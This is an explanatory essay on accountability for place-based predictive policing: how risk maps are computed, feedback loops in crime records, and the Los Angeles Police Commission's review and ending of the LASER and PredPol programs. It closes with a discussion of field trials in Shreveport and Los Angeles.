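# Accountability for police patrols guided by algorithmic risk maps: who reviews deployment and when a program should end

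## How a crime forecast becomes a patrol, and who answers for each step

Predictive policing is the use of statistical software to forecast crime so that police can act before it happens. Place-based forecasting estimates where and when crimes will occur. Person-based forecasting scores named individuals by their expected risk of offending or of becoming a victim. The Chicago police, for example, kept a scored list of people likely to shoot someone or be shot, according to the National Academies' *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2024), the summary of a two-day workshop. Risk maps are place-based. Software divides a city into small cells and marks those with higher predicted crime for a coming period, and police send patrols there.

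Crime clusters in a small number of places, and police were concentrating officers there long before they had forecasting software. Criminologists call this hot spots policing. Jerry Ratcliffe, a criminologist at Temple University who joined the police some forty years ago, told the workshop that sergeants then sent extra officers wherever they thought crime was likely. He considers even imperfect algorithms an improvement, partly because no outsider could inspect a sergeant's hunch.

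A map can be inspected, but the people it affects are harder to identify than those on a person-based list. Someone on such a list can at least ask for his score and dispute it. A map can affect any resident, shopkeeper or passer-by on a marked street, and someone whom an officer stops there may never learn that the map existed.

### From crime records to a ranked map

The simplest way to rank cells is to average the number of recorded crimes in each over recent weeks. The best-known commercial method came from the company PredPol, whose software the Los Angeles police used. It borrows from earthquake research: each crime raises the expected number of further crimes nearby for a while, as an earthquake raises the chance of aftershocks. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, give the score of a cell as

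score = μ + the sum, over past crimes in the cell, of θ × ω × e^(−ω × days since the crime)

Here μ is the cell's ordinary daily crime rate, θ is the average number of follow-on crimes that one crime sets off, and ω is the rate at which the effect fades. With invented values of μ = 0.02 thefts a day, θ = 0.3 and ω = 0.1, a theft two days ago adds about 0.025 to the score, and a theft ten days ago adds 0.011. Adding both to μ gives 0.056 expected thefts a day, or one every eighteen days.

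The software repeats this for every cell, sorts the results and marks the highest-ranked cells. In *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) simulated this procedure for Bogotá and marked the top 50 cells, about 5.7 percent of the city's area. They chose a small number because police can patrol only a small part of a city effectively. Because the cutoff depends on rank rather than a fixed level of danger, the software marks as many cells on a quiet night as on a violent one.

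The input also includes only recorded incidents, not all crime. As Ensign and colleagues point out, PredPol's method therefore forecasts where incidents will be recorded.

### One forecast box through one shift

Suppose the software marks twenty cells in one police district for a Friday evening. One cell covers a bar and part of a railway station's parking lot, and its forecast is for thefts from cars. It ranks third, with a score of 0.080. The cell measures 125 by 125 meters, the size used in the national system that the Dutch police ended in 2025 after ten years.

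By this point, the vendor has designed the formula, and police managers have decided which crimes to count and how many boxes to mark. An auditor can question those choices later only if the force has saved the map along with the crime records and settings used to make it. If each night's map overwrites the last, nobody can reconstruct why this box ranked third.

A crime analyst, the police employee who reads the forecast alongside other information, finds that one theft was recorded twice because the owner telephoned and also filled in an online form. Without the duplicate, the score drops to 0.056 and the box falls to sixteenth place. The bar closed a month ago, so part of the ordinary rate reflects customers who no longer park there. Detectives also arrested a suspect on Tuesday, but a concert will fill the parking lot tonight. The analyst recommends short visits and writes down why. A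 supervisor or an outside inspector could later read a year of these notes and count how often the analyst advised against patrolling a box. If the analyst never did, the human review adds little. RAND, a research organization, listed the belief that "the computer will do everything for you" as a myth in its 2013 guide to predictive policing.

The area commander, the officer in charge of the district, decides on deployment, meaning where officers patrol and what they do there. She accepts the box, orders two fifteen-minute visits and asks for a walk through the parking lot. Her approved plan records these decisions. It should also list the boxes she turned down, so that a later reader can tell which boxes she considered and rejected and which ones everyone overlooked. Her superiors can question the plan, and so can an oversight body if it can obtain a copy. An oversight body is an institution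 outside the chain of command with power to examine the program, such as a civilian commission or an inspector general.

At 9:41 an officer drives in. He can sit in a visible car, walk around, talk to the station staff or stop a man who is looking through car windows. The forecast affects people through this choice, in which the software has no part. Nancy La Vigne, then director of the US National Institute of Justice, told the National Academies workshop that the field needs better guidance on how police should respond to a predicted hot spot, and that without it officers may just enforce more. A stop may leave a form and body-camera video that a supervisor, a complaints office or a court can examine, but a walk may leave no record.

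The car's GPS receiver records that it left the marked area at 9:53. The system logs twelve minutes of dosage, the recorded time that police spend in a marked area. Whoever set the rules for the log decided what counts as a visit, and the log records twelve minutes of walking among parked cars the same way as twelve minutes of paperwork in the car. But anyone who has both the log and the commander's plan can see that she ordered thirty minutes in the area and the police spent twelve.

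### What it takes to hold someone to account

These records make accountability possible, but they are not enough to establish it. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor must explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. A force that publishes its risk maps online is transparent, but its commander is not accountable in this sense unless a particular body can question her about them. Similarly, a public meeting before the purchase is consultation rather than accountability.

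The consequences can be informal, such as damaging publicity, and a different body from the one that asks the questions may impose them. Bovens notes that audit offices can often expose mismanagement and recommend improvements but cannot enforce them, so they depend on a parliament to apply pressure. An inspector general who reviews patrols may depend on a city council in the same way.

Different bodies also answer different questions, and answering one well does little to settle the others. The parking lot alone raises four questions.

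The usual measure of forecast accuracy is the hit rate, the share of forecasts that are followed by a matching crime in the marked place and period. Even a perfect estimate can have a low hit rate, because if the score of 0.056 is exactly right, a theft will follow on only about one day in eighteen. The hit rate is useful when compared with that of a plain count of past crimes, or of boxes drawn at random. Patrols also change the hit rate, lowering it when a thief sees the police car and goes home, even if the forecast was sound, and raising it when an officer finds a broken window that nobody would have reported.

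Whether the deployment was sensible depends on what the analyst and commander knew that evening and what else the officers could have been doing. To judge that, a reviewer needs the notes and the plan, not just the hit rate.

A court or complaints body judges whether an officer acted lawfully by examining the individual encounter. The lawfulness of a search does not depend on whether a theft later occurs in the area the map flagged.

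Deciding whether the program should exist means weighing its costs, its effect on crime, the burden on residents and other uses of the money. An elected body is better placed to do this than the commander who runs the patrols, but most research offers it little help. Youngsub Lee of University College London told the National Academies workshop that he and his colleagues had reviewed 161 studies of place-based forecasting. Only six tested an intervention in the field with a strong design, and their results ranged from no effect to a moderate one. The other 155 analyzed past data and dealt mainly with the accuracy of predictions.

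### The feedback loop

Patrols produce crime records, which the software then reads. A feedback loop arises when the records from one round of patrols make the software direct more patrols to the same place.

Take two neighborhoods, North and South, with equal amounts of crime. Police used to patrol North more heavily, so the records start with 60 crimes there and 40 in South. Each week the software sends every patrol to the neighborhood with more records, and officers discover ten crimes wherever they go. Victims in each neighborhood also report ten crimes a week. After ten weeks the records depend heavily on which crimes the force feeds into the software:

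| Crimes that enter the records | North | South | North's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those that officers discover | 160 | 40 | 80% |
| Officers' discoveries and victims' reports | 260 | 140 | 65% |
| Only those that victims report | 160 | 140 | 53% |

North's true share of crime is 50 percent. Officers discover crimes only where they patrol, so those records reinforce the software's existing forecast. Victims report crimes from both neighborhoods whether or not a patrol car is nearby, and their reports bring the estimate closer to the true share. When the software uses both kinds of record, the victims' reports only partly correct the error, and its estimate of North's share moves gradually toward two-thirds.

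The problem persists under a less extreme rule than sending every patrol to one area. Ensign and colleagues analyzed a model in which the chance of visiting an area is proportional to the crimes recorded there so far. If officers find a crime on 10 percent of visits to one area and 11 percent of visits to the other, the model eventually sends every patrol to the second area, because the higher rate produces more records, which lead to more visits and still more records. The same happened when they used estimates of drug use in two parts of Oakland. The part with more estimated drug use warranted 56.7 percent of patrols but eventually received all of them in the model.

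Including victims' reports changed that result a great deal. When reports and discoveries have equal weight, the paper's formula gives the busier part a long-run share of about 60 percent, which is slightly too high. The calculation assumes that reports accurately reflect true crime. Ensign and colleagues also propose correcting the forecast by discarding discovered crimes in proportion to how often police visit the area. If 90 percent of patrols go to one neighborhood, the force discards 90 percent of the discoveries made there before it updates the forecast. This correction requires a crime database that separates what officers found from what residents reported. An oversight body can check whether the database does this without understanding the algorithm.

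Vendors have used this distinction to defend their products. PredPol said that it left out arrests and drug offenses, and the makers of a rival product, HunchLab, said that their crime data came from victims. Akpinar and colleagues tested this defense by simulating crime in Bogotá from survey figures on how many residents of each district had been victims and how many had told the police. They then trained a PredPol-style model on the reported crimes alone. In Usaquén, where 13 percent of victims reported, the model marked 20.4 percent as many hot spots as the simulated district had. In Kennedy, where 28 percent reported, it marked 126.1 percent as many. Patrols had no influence on these data, so the distortion came from differences in how often victims reported crime. Reporting partly depends on how people see the police. *Permanent and transitory crime risk in variable-density hot spot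 analysis* (2025) cites research in which residents who saw the police as just and legitimate were more willing to report. Heavy-handed patrols could therefore reduce the reports that would correct the map.

The loop does not require sophisticated software. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) ran a PredPol-style model and two ordinary crime-density maps on Baltimore's crime records for 300 simulated days, in eight settings. The spread of police across neighborhoods grew more unequal under the PredPol-style model in all eight settings, and in six under a density map that used only the last month's crimes. Averaged over the whole period, the PredPol-style model was still more accurate and usually more even-handed. It moved officers toward Black neighborhoods when the input was aggravated assaults, but mostly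 toward White neighborhoods when the input was all crimes, so the direction of the drift was less predictable than the public debate suggests. The simulation treated recorded crime as all crime and gave patrols no deterrent effect, so it is weak evidence about Baltimore's actual streets. It is better evidence that a city does not escape the loop just by replacing its forecasting software with a simple crime map.

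### Why a fall in crime is not enough

PredPol reported crime drops of 8 to 30 percent among its customers, depending on the place and type of crime. Such a figure cannot show what the patrols achieved, because crime might have fallen without them. Suppose that thefts from cars in a district's forecast boxes fall from 100 to 80 in a year, while in a similar district without forecasts they fall from 100 to 82. The second district is the comparison area, used to estimate what would have happened anyway. By that estimate, the forecasts prevented two thefts at most, a difference that chance alone could easily produce.

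Crime figures for forecast boxes are especially likely to make patrols look effective, because the software picks boxes just after a burst of crime. It picked the box at the station after two thefts in ten days, when the usual rate there is one in fifty days. Thefts would probably fall over the next ten days even if no officer patrolled the box.

A comparison can also mislead if thieves move from the patrolled boxes into the comparison area next door, because crime there rises and the program looks better than it is. If the dosage logs show that officers spent as much time in the comparison area as in the boxes, the comparison can't measure the effect of extra patrols. The safest design is to have the software mark more places than police will patrol, then assign patrols to some of them at random.

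*Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020) describes a controlled trial in Pittsburgh with encouraging results. The forecasts used selected offenses and emergency calls but left out arrests and drug offenses. Akpinar and colleagues report that serious violent crime fell by 34 percent in temporary hot spots and by 24 percent in chronic ones, with no sign that it had moved nearby, and that officers made four arrests in about 20,000 patrols. To get evidence of this quality, the area commander has to leave some marked places without extra patrols and be ready to explain that to the people who live there.

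## Los Angeles: a civilian commission and its inspector general examine the patrols

The Los Angeles Police Department had been sending patrols to forecast boxes for seven years when the Board of Police Commissioners, or Police Commission, ordered a review of the practice. The mayor appoints the commission's five members, who are civilian volunteers, according to The Appeal's *LAPD retreats from ‘predictive policing,’ for now*. The commission has its own investigator, the inspector general. After police officers beat Rodney King in 1991, an independent inquiry concluded that the commission had too few staff to oversee the force and recommended that it set up the inspector general's office, according to a history of reforms that the Los Angeles Police Commission (2021) sent to the city council.

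MuckRock's *Eight years in, LAPD can’t measure PredPol’s effect on crime* traces the push for a review to the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a local group that wants to abolish the police. In May 2018 the coalition published a report attacking the department's forecasting programs and asked the inspector general to investigate them. The commission held a public meeting about the programs in July, and on August 14 it directed the inspector general, Mark Smith, to examine two of them, Operation LASER and PredPol, along with a survey tool. The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General published his findings in March 2019 as *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies*.

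### Who chose the places

Operation LASER began in 2011 in Newton, one of the department's 21 geographic areas, and had spread to 16 of them by the time of the review. In the location-based half of the program, a crime analyst plotted past violent and gun crime as a heat map, drew a zone around the densest cluster and took it to the area commander, who could accept it, reject it or change its size. An approved zone stayed in place for at least nine months. Officers who knew the streets picked "anchor points" connected with the crimes there, such as a liquor store or a parking lot. At the end of 2018 the city had 40 zones.

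The other half of LASER was a list of "chronic offenders." Analysts were supposed to score people on their records, using rules such as five points for each recent arrest for a violent crime and one for each "quality" contact with police. Smith found that some areas ignored the points and took names from detectives or patrol officers. On the active list, 37 people had a score of zero.

PredPol drew its boxes without an analyst. Twice a day, the software used ten years of crime records to mark places where it predicted thefts of or from cars over the next twelve hours. Officers visited the boxes when they had no radio calls to answer. Smith's review describes no step at which an area commander approved them. A commissioner could ask the commander who had accepted a LASER zone why police were watching it, but the only explanation for a PredPol box was the software's ranking.

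The review gives the size of a PredPol box as 500 square feet, or about 22 feet on a side, which is almost certainly a mistake. BuzzFeed News, reporting the company's own claims, described plots of 500 by 500 feet, and the Los Angeles Times' *LAPD changing controversial program that uses data* (2019) gave the same dimensions. A box of that size covers nearly six acres, about 1.5 times the area of a Dutch one. The size affects how to interpret the visit times below, because a car driving at 25 miles an hour crosses 500 feet in about 14 seconds.

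### What the tracking systems recorded

Smith's staff had access that no outside group had, working directly in the department's databases and dashboards and interviewing personnel in eight areas. The department gave them two documents about the chronic-offender list but appeared to have no formal orders or manual for LASER as a whole, so each area had adapted the program to its own needs. Three areas had chosen anchor points outside any zone, where the system recorded no LASER dosage.

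For 2018 the department credited its LASER zones with 138,498 hours of dosage, or 379 hours a day. The total looks very different once the hours are split by the status code attached to each car:

| Status of the car | Hours in 2018 | Share of all dosage |
|---|---|---|
| Not in service | 70,975 | 51% |
| At a scene, usually after a radio call | 26,540 | 19% |
| Mainly activity that officers started themselves | 9,365 | 7% |
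| All other codes, including blank entries | 31,618 | 23% |

The cars not in service were empty and parked. The department counted them because it believed that even an empty police car deters crime. But Hollenbeck, Southwest and Hollywood each had a zone that included a police building, so cars parked in the station lots added to the figures. Up to a third of the city's dosage for the year may have come from such cars. Hollenbeck reported 53,841 hours, more than twice as many as any other area.

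Smith was particularly interested in the time officers filled on their own initiative, because it includes stops of drivers and pedestrians. This time came to about half an hour per zone per day.

For PredPol, Smith examined GPS records from January 2019. Police cars made 24,247 visits to 1,359 boxes and spent about 1,293 hours there. About 74 percent of the visits lasted less than a minute, and more than half lasted 30 seconds or less. Smith concluded that in most cases officers had probably just driven through or past, which fits the 14-second crossing time. The visits of less than a minute accounted for at most 184 hours, a seventh of the total.

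Most of the recorded time came from a small number of longer visits, and many of those records were doubtful. Five visits were recorded as lasting more than ten hours, but the officers' activity logs showed them answering calls and doing other work in the surrounding area. The two boxes with the most recorded time both contained police buildings, and they accounted for 30 percent of all visits longer than an hour. One of these boxes had 458 visits in the month.

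The count of 1,359 also leaves out any box that the software marked but no police car entered, so it cannot show what share of the forecasts police acted on.

The department kept a second record of PredPol dosage, which disagreed with the first. A dashboard from the data company Palantir relied on officers to enter a code when they reached a box and close it when they left, while PredPol's own site used GPS. For 2018, the dashboard showed 3,877 hours in Devonshire and 9 in Harbor, while PredPol's site showed 901 and 373. The dashboard's total could be too high if officers forgot to sign off, or too low if they never signed on. The GPS figures also had problems involving police buildings. Smith could not reconcile the two records and gave up on analyzing PredPol by quarter and by area.

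### Why the effect on crime remained unknown

On the Palantir dashboard, PredPol dosage rose by 41 percent from 2017 to 2018, while vehicle crime fell by 3 percent. Because the dosage figure depended on officers entering a code, some of the rise in dosage could reflect officers entering the code more carefully.

The LASER figures allowed a slightly better comparison, because Smith could also count violent crime in the rest of the same areas. Violent crime fell by 5 percent inside the zones and 4 percent outside them. The zones did better than their surroundings in seven of thirteen areas and the same or worse in the other six, which is about what chance would produce. Violent crime did not track dosage either. Compared with a year earlier, it fell by 2 percent in the first quarter of 2018, when dosage was up 23 percent, and by 9 percent in the fourth quarter, when dosage was down 17 percent.

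The statistics do not show that the patrols failed, and Smith warned against drawing strong conclusions from them. Analysts had picked the zones for their high crime, so the surrounding streets were a poor comparison area, and Smith could not separate LASER's effects from those of everything else the police were doing.

The department had older, more favorable results. Smith noted that a randomized trial of PredPol in three areas of the city had reported less crime, but the trial provided little evidence about the citywide program of 2018. For LASER, the main evidence came from a research firm, Justice & Security Strategies, which reported that homicides in Newton fell from 36 in 2011 to 16 in 2012. The firm had helped design the program and received about $413,000 of the roughly $900,000 in federal grants spent on it. Its evaluations covered 2011 and 2012, before any of the other fifteen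 areas joined.

### The burden on residents

Smith thought PredPol's impact on the community was limited. Most visits were very short, and nearly two-thirds of the boxes had ten visits or fewer in the month. The most visited boxes tended to be shopping centers, large intersections and police buildings rather than residential streets. He reached a similar view of LASER's anchor points, most of which were businesses. Officers' contacts with the owners and managers mainly involved advice, offers of help or requests for information. The 766 recorded activities at anchor points included 82 arrests, but the entries generally didn't show whether LASER had led to them.

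Smith inferred from the short visits that the burden was small, which is reasonable for the average box. But the GPS logs he relied on do not record whom officers stopped, and a search burdens the person searched even if most patrol cars pass through without stopping. Smith saw this gap and asked for data linking the boxes to enforcement inside them. He did not compare the boxes with the racial makeup of the surrounding neighborhoods, although the main public charge against PredPol was that it brought heavier policing to Black and Latino neighborhoods.

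Smith did compare racial shares for the chronic-offender list. Of the 233 people active on it, 31 percent were Black and 53 percent were Latino, close to the shares among people the department had arrested for violent crimes. LPE Project's *Co-optation and Counterinsurgency in Surveillance Reform*, an essay that makes the coalition's case, puts the Black share at nearly half and compares it with a city population that is less than a tenth Black. The two percentages may describe different groups, since Smith counted only active entries. Even if they matched, the two sides would still disagree about the baseline, because anyone who thinks that arrests partly reflect where police look for crime will not accept them as neutral.

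Jamie Garcia, an organizer with the coalition, told MuckRock that the review had ignored the programs' effect on human and civil rights. The coalition had asked for the review, but it lacked Smith's official access to the databases and was suing the city for records of how the LASER zones had affected residents.

### Recommendations that assumed the program would continue

For location-based programs, Smith recommended that the department write down how areas should choose LASER zones and anchor points, when they should reassess the zones, and what officers should do there. He also recommended that it keep police buildings out of zones and boxes and reconcile the two sets of PredPol figures. The department would report regularly to the commission and the public on dosage, crime, the places police targeted, and the results. Smith also advised it to look for independent evaluators and to consider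 asking residents and the commission for their views before starting a program or significantly changing one.

Smith did not recommend ending PredPol, or suspending it while the department repaired its records. He also did not name a result that would count against the program at a later review. The department could follow all his recommendations on location-based policing, find that the patrols had no effect, and still have no obligation to stop them.

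### How the two programs ended

The commission discussed the review at a hearing on April 9, 2019. Commissioner Dale Bonner asked why the department would not stop using its location-based tools while it revised them. "Why not push the pause button?" he said, according to Courthouse News' *LAPD Says It Will Dump Data-Driven Policing Tools*. Police Chief Michel Moore answered that giving up PredPol altogether would put officers at a disadvantage, and promised a manual with fair and defensible rules. Bonner compared revising the tools while using them to working on a car while it drives down the highway. The commissioners ordered the department to report back on its plans, and PredPol stayed in use.

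Moore and other department leaders decided to end LASER the next day, according to the Los Angeles Times' *LAPD ends another data-driven crime program touted to target violent offenders* (2019). The department's spokesman said the data had been inconsistent and the department wanted to reassess them. Commissioner Shane Murphy Goldsmith instead described the decision as a recognition that the programs had eroded public trust. The department had already stopped issuing its lists of chronic offenders the previous August, but the public did not learn of this until March.

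Inconsistent data cannot be the whole explanation, because PredPol's two dosage records also differed, by a factor of four in Devonshire and forty in Harbor. But LASER, unlike PredPol, had a list of named people, many of whom the department had selected in ways it could not document. That list was much harder to defend in a public hearing than a map of car thefts.

The commission took up PredPol again on October 15, 2019. Department leaders proposed a unit to oversee all data-driven strategies, consultation with community groups before any new data program, and periodic public reports. Officers would also stop logging on to their computers to record the time they spent in PredPol boxes. This removed the less reliable of the two dosage records, but also the only one in which officers stated that they were in a box because of the forecast. The remaining record, from GPS, does not show why officers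 were there.

The commission's handling of the vote weakened its claim to speak for the public. Commissioner Sandra Figueroa-Villa recused herself. Her nonprofit had accepted $7,500 from the company in 2014, when the company was trying to expand its business with the department, and she had not disclosed the donation at earlier meetings. Goldsmith was absent. Protesters disrupted the public comment period and ignored an order to leave until a police officer declared an unlawful assembly. After the public had left, the three remaining commissioners unanimously approved the changes. A week later, the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition demanded that they annul the vote, according to its *Abolish Carceral Technologies* page.

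Six months later, in a memo dated April 15, 2020, the department said it would stop using PredPol at once. The memo, quoted by BuzzFeed News, gave as reasons the city's financial crisis and the pandemic, which had brought an "immediate freeze of new contractual agreements" and orders to cut spending. Moore spoke of "cost projections of hundreds of thousands of dollars," according to The Next Web's *LAPD ditches predictive policing program accused of racial bias* (2020).

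This is puzzling, because Smith had written a year earlier that the department was getting the software free. Moore probably meant the price of a new contract. The memo refers to a freeze on new agreements, and The Next Web reported that the department was letting its nine-year agreement with the company expire. Smith did mention indirect costs, mainly for the PredPol pages on the Palantir dashboard, but the department kept using Palantir for other work, so dropping PredPol would have saved little there. Moore did not break the sum down in the remarks that the press quoted, so this explanation is an inference.

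The coalition rejected the budget explanation. Hamid Khan, one of its leaders, told BuzzFeed News that the decision was clearly the result of organizing, and the coalition's *Organizing against and exposing LAPD’s use of data to criminalize communities* credits its campaign with ending both programs. The evidence for that claim is strong for LASER, which ended one day after a hearing that the coalition had done much to bring about. The timing of PredPol's end fits the spending freeze better. Both explanations can be true, however, because when the bill arrived, the department had spent a year under public pressure to show that the software reduced crime and still could not do so, which made it an easy item to cut. Moore had told the commission in 2019 that officers would suffer without PredPol, but now he said that the department's crime analysts had similar tools and could do the work for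 the time being.

### What replaced PredPol

In the same month, the department published a guidebook to a new strategy that still uses maps to direct patrols, *Data-Informed Community-Focused Policing in the Los Angeles Police Department* (Hackman, Medina and colleagues, 2021). Analysts in each area use the department's own software to plot recorded crime as density maps and look for clusters and sudden rises. Places where crime has increased over the past year become "Neighborhood Engagement Areas," where officers are to work with residents and businesses on causes such as poor lighting. Police are also meant to concentrate on stretches of one or two blocks.

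The guidebook sets out a weekday routine. The area commander and staff review recent crime and assign places to patrol, which the department calls missions. At eleven o'clock, commanders across a region join a conference call to explain their figures and discuss where extra officers should go. Any area that receives extra officers has until one o'clock to send a packet listing the mission location, recent crimes, wanted suspects, stolen cars and community events.

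Under this arrangement, a commander chooses each place to patrol and has to explain the choice, which no commander did for PredPol boxes. However, commanders explain their choices to their own superiors, on the call and at the department's regular crime meetings.

The targets used in these discussions could easily mislead the participants. The department sets each area an annual goal for each type of crime and divides it by 52 to get a weekly goal. Missions are supposed to go where an area is missing its goals or close to it. Suppose an area's goal is 520 burglaries a year, or ten a week, and its true average is exactly ten. Chance alone will push it over the goal in about four weeks out of ten. Each time, the area's police must explain the excess in writing and propose a strategy, and burglaries will probably fall the following week whatever the strategy was.

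The new maps are also still vulnerable to the feedback loop. Hackman and colleagues limit the analysis of crime reports to four elements (the type of incident, its location, its date and time, and the day of the week), but their list adds a fifth entry for "any other necessary elements," such as suspect or vehicle information. Analysts planning missions also read arrest reports and the cards that officers fill in after questioning people in the street, and officers produce more of both where they already patrol.

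The guidebook describes a system, Automated Officer Location Capture, that should improve the measurement of dosage. It logs each officer's position through the day, so supervisors can check whether officers spent enough time in their assigned places. If it tracks officers rather than vehicles, empty cars in a station lot should no longer count as patrols. The plan for evaluation is weaker. Smith had recommended independent evaluation, but the Office of Operations, which wrote the guidebook, is also responsible for judging whether the strategy works. The chapter on assessment also doesn't provide for comparison areas.

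The guidebook describes what the department planned at the start of the decade. It does not show how area commanders direct patrols in 2025 and 2026, or whether the daily calls and mission packets are still in use.

### The case for abolition and the chief's reply

The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition saw the new strategy as the old one renamed. In its *Letter to LAPC Regarding Data-Informed Community Policing* (2020), the coalition told the commission that the "micro-geographic locations" in the guidebook were hot spots, and that the guidebook's program for people on parole or probation looked like a reorganized chronic-offender list. It demanded an end to all location-based and offender-based policing and to the Palantir contract. In *Before the Bullet Hits the Body* (2018), the report that opened its campaign, the coalition had expressly declined to ask for more transparency or oversight.

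Its argument starts from the crime records, which reflect earlier police decisions about which offenses to pursue and which neighborhoods to watch. Los Angeles is so segregated that a map of places is in effect a map of race and class. The feedback loop therefore keeps sending patrols back to the same Black, Latino and poor neighborhoods. If this is right, most of Smith's remedies would not fix the problem, since a department could log every minute of dosage correctly and do the same harm.

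Moore responded several times in 2019 that PredPol forecast only the location of property crimes and used no information about individuals. He said the department's algorithms did not take race or gender into account and its data programs had helped bring crime to its lowest level in years. In April he asked the commissioners, "If not this, then what?" He argued that the police had limited resources and needed some way to decide where to go.

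Leaving race out of the software does not answer the argument about segregation, because location can reveal much of the same information. Moore claimed more about falling crime than the inspector general's evidence supported. His last question is harder to dismiss, because a department without maps would still have to decide where to send officers, perhaps on a sergeant's hunch.

The coalition also made claims that are difficult to verify. In its letter, it connected eight police killings between March and October 2016 with LASER and gang operations in South Los Angeles. Smith searched the records of the 637 people in the chronic-offender database and found no use of force in the most serious category that appeared to stem from LASER, but his search would have missed anyone not in the database. Still, a death during an operation in a violent district does not by itself show that a mapped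 zone contributed to it.

Part of this dispute is about whether police should patrol such neighborhoods at all, which no audit could settle. But much of it depends on how many crimes the patrols prevented and how many people officers stopped in the boxes, and after eight years the department had no reliable figure for either.

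## Field trials in Shreveport, Los Angeles and Philadelphia: what commanders and officers did with the forecasts

The PredPol trial in Los Angeles that Smith mentioned is one of several controlled trials of forecasts by American police. In that trial and two others, in Shreveport and Philadelphia, researchers randomly chose which districts or days got the forecast, so other differences between the groups should balance out. But commanders and officers decided how to act on the forecasts, and in all three cities the researchers had much less control over the patrols than over the maps.

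### Shreveport: one forecast, two kinds of patrol

The National Institute of Justice (NIJ), the US Justice Department's research agency, funded a 2012 trial by the police in Shreveport, Louisiana, and RAND's evaluation of it. The police department's analysts built the model themselves instead of using a vendor's product.

The analysts divided districts into squares 400 feet on a side and estimated each square's chance of at least one property crime in the coming month. Their seven inputs included recent thefts and burglaries, calls about disorderly conduct, juvenile arrests, and residents on probation or parole. They colored a square orange if its estimated chance was 40 to 60 percent and red if it was higher. Those estimates were probably far too high. When the analysts checked the model against the second half of 2011, a red square had only a 25 percent chance of a crime in a given month,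 or 68 percent if they also counted crimes within 400 feet.

Six of Shreveport's thirteen police districts took part in the trial for 29 weeks. The department grouped them by crime level and randomly chose three to receive the forecasts, while the other three kept using their usual maps of recent crimes. Both groups used overtime for special patrols against property crime, so the trial was meant to compare two ways of choosing where those patrols went.

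The plan relied on monthly meetings where commanders would agree on what officers should do in the marked squares, but the meetings never took place. The police chief supported the trial, but the team running it was not allowed to tell district commanders how to use the predictions.

The commanders used the forecasts differently. In Districts A and B, which shared a command, a crime analyst came to roll call and helped choose the squares. Officers patrolled those squares in two cars, two to a car, and did not answer routine calls. They stopped people for minor violations, such as walking in the street beside a sidewalk, and checked their records. They arrested some and asked others about burglaries nearby. In District C, a lieutenant gave officers the map, and they largely decided for themselves what to do. They patrolled alone, also answered calls, and concentrated on truancy and drugs,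 which the commander considered the source of the district's crime.

Officers in the three districts worked about 1,200 overtime hours a month on the patrols from June to August, but about 400 a month from September on. Leave, illness and injuries reduced the number of officers available in Districts A and B. In District C, officers preferred other overtime, and few of the available cars had air conditioning. The department's records would have shown the drop by the end of September, but without the monthly meetings, no one regularly asked the commanders about it.

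Property crime fell by about 40 offenses per forecast district compared with the same months of 2011, and by about 24 per control district. The difference of 16 has a standard error of 54, which gives a rough 95 percent range from 121 fewer crimes per forecast district to 89 more, relative to the control districts. Districts had averaged 357 crimes. RAND calculated that crime would have had to fall by about 30 percent for the trial to detect the drop reliably.

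This result is too imprecise to show that the forecasts failed. They may have pointed to the wrong places, to places the police already knew, or to the right places, which too few officers then visited. Police in the control districts also sharply increased special operations against holiday theft near the end of the trial. In November, crime in those districts was 22 percent below the previous year's level, while crime in the forecast districts was about 20 percent above it. The extra patrols, rather than the maps, could explain that gap.

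The program's best results came from Districts A and B, where property crime fell by 35 percent over the first four months relative to the matched control districts. District C showed no significant change. This is weak evidence that the forecasts work when commanders use them properly, because RAND ran eighteen tests in its exploratory analysis, and the forecast and control groups had diverged by as much at several points in the previous five years. Even if the fall was real, the more likely cause is what officers did in the squares, since District C had the same kind of forecast. Officers in Districts A and B also credited the focused patrols, and some remarked on seeing a new map that they already knew where the hot spots were.

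Officers also believed that the patrols had improved relations with residents, some of whom now waved at police cars. RAND's evidence for this came from police interviews and focus groups. The department had not systematically collected records of street questioning before the trial, so it could not say whether officers were now stopping more people.

RAND estimated that the forecast districts spent 6 to 10 percent less than the control districts. However, their officers worked 5,233 hours, compared with 5,999 in the control districts, and commanders had struggled to fill the shifts. Nobody told RAND that the hours fell because the program was working, so some of the saving may have come from patrols that did not happen.

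### Los Angeles and Kent: the algorithm against the analysts

Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, avoided many of the problems of the Shreveport trial by randomizing days instead of districts. In three divisions of the Los Angeles police, a crime analyst and the PredPol-style algorithm each prepared a map with the same number of boxes, 150 meters on a side. Officers then received one of the two maps at random. The maps looked identical, and neither officers nor commanders knew that there were two kinds. The trial covered 510 days of patrols across the three divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Officers were to "get in the box" when they had time and use their own judgment about what to do there.

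The same officers worked from both maps, so differences between commanders could not favor either map. The researchers also compared accuracy in boxes that officers had not been told to patrol, so the patrols' effect on crime counts would not distort the comparison. In Kent, England, they tested only accuracy and sent no patrols. The table shows the share of an area's target crimes that fell inside the boxes, unlike the hit rate, which counts forecasts rather than crimes.

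| Area | Algorithm | Analyst | Simple count of the past week's crimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maidstone, Kent | 9.8% | 6.8% | 6.2% |
| Sevenoaks, Kent | 6.8% | 4.0% | 3.5% |
| Southwest, Los Angeles | 4.7% | 2.1% | 2.9% |

The algorithm clearly outperformed the analysts, who did statistically no better than a map that ranked places by the previous week's crimes. The Los Angeles analysts spent up to two hours a day on their boxes and mostly followed recent incidents. The Kent analyst spent three or four hours, mainly on where known offenders lived and worked.

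The algorithm, by contrast, used a full year of records, and its boxes moved slowly. In Southwest, 62 percent of them were in the same place thirty days later, compared with 3 percent of the analyst's boxes. Much of the algorithm's advantage may therefore have come from returning to places with persistent crime, which an analyst could also find by counting a year's incidents. Mohler and colleagues reported comparisons with three-day and seven-day counts, but not with a one-year count. They do cite tests on historical data in which statistical models outperformed standard hot spot maps.

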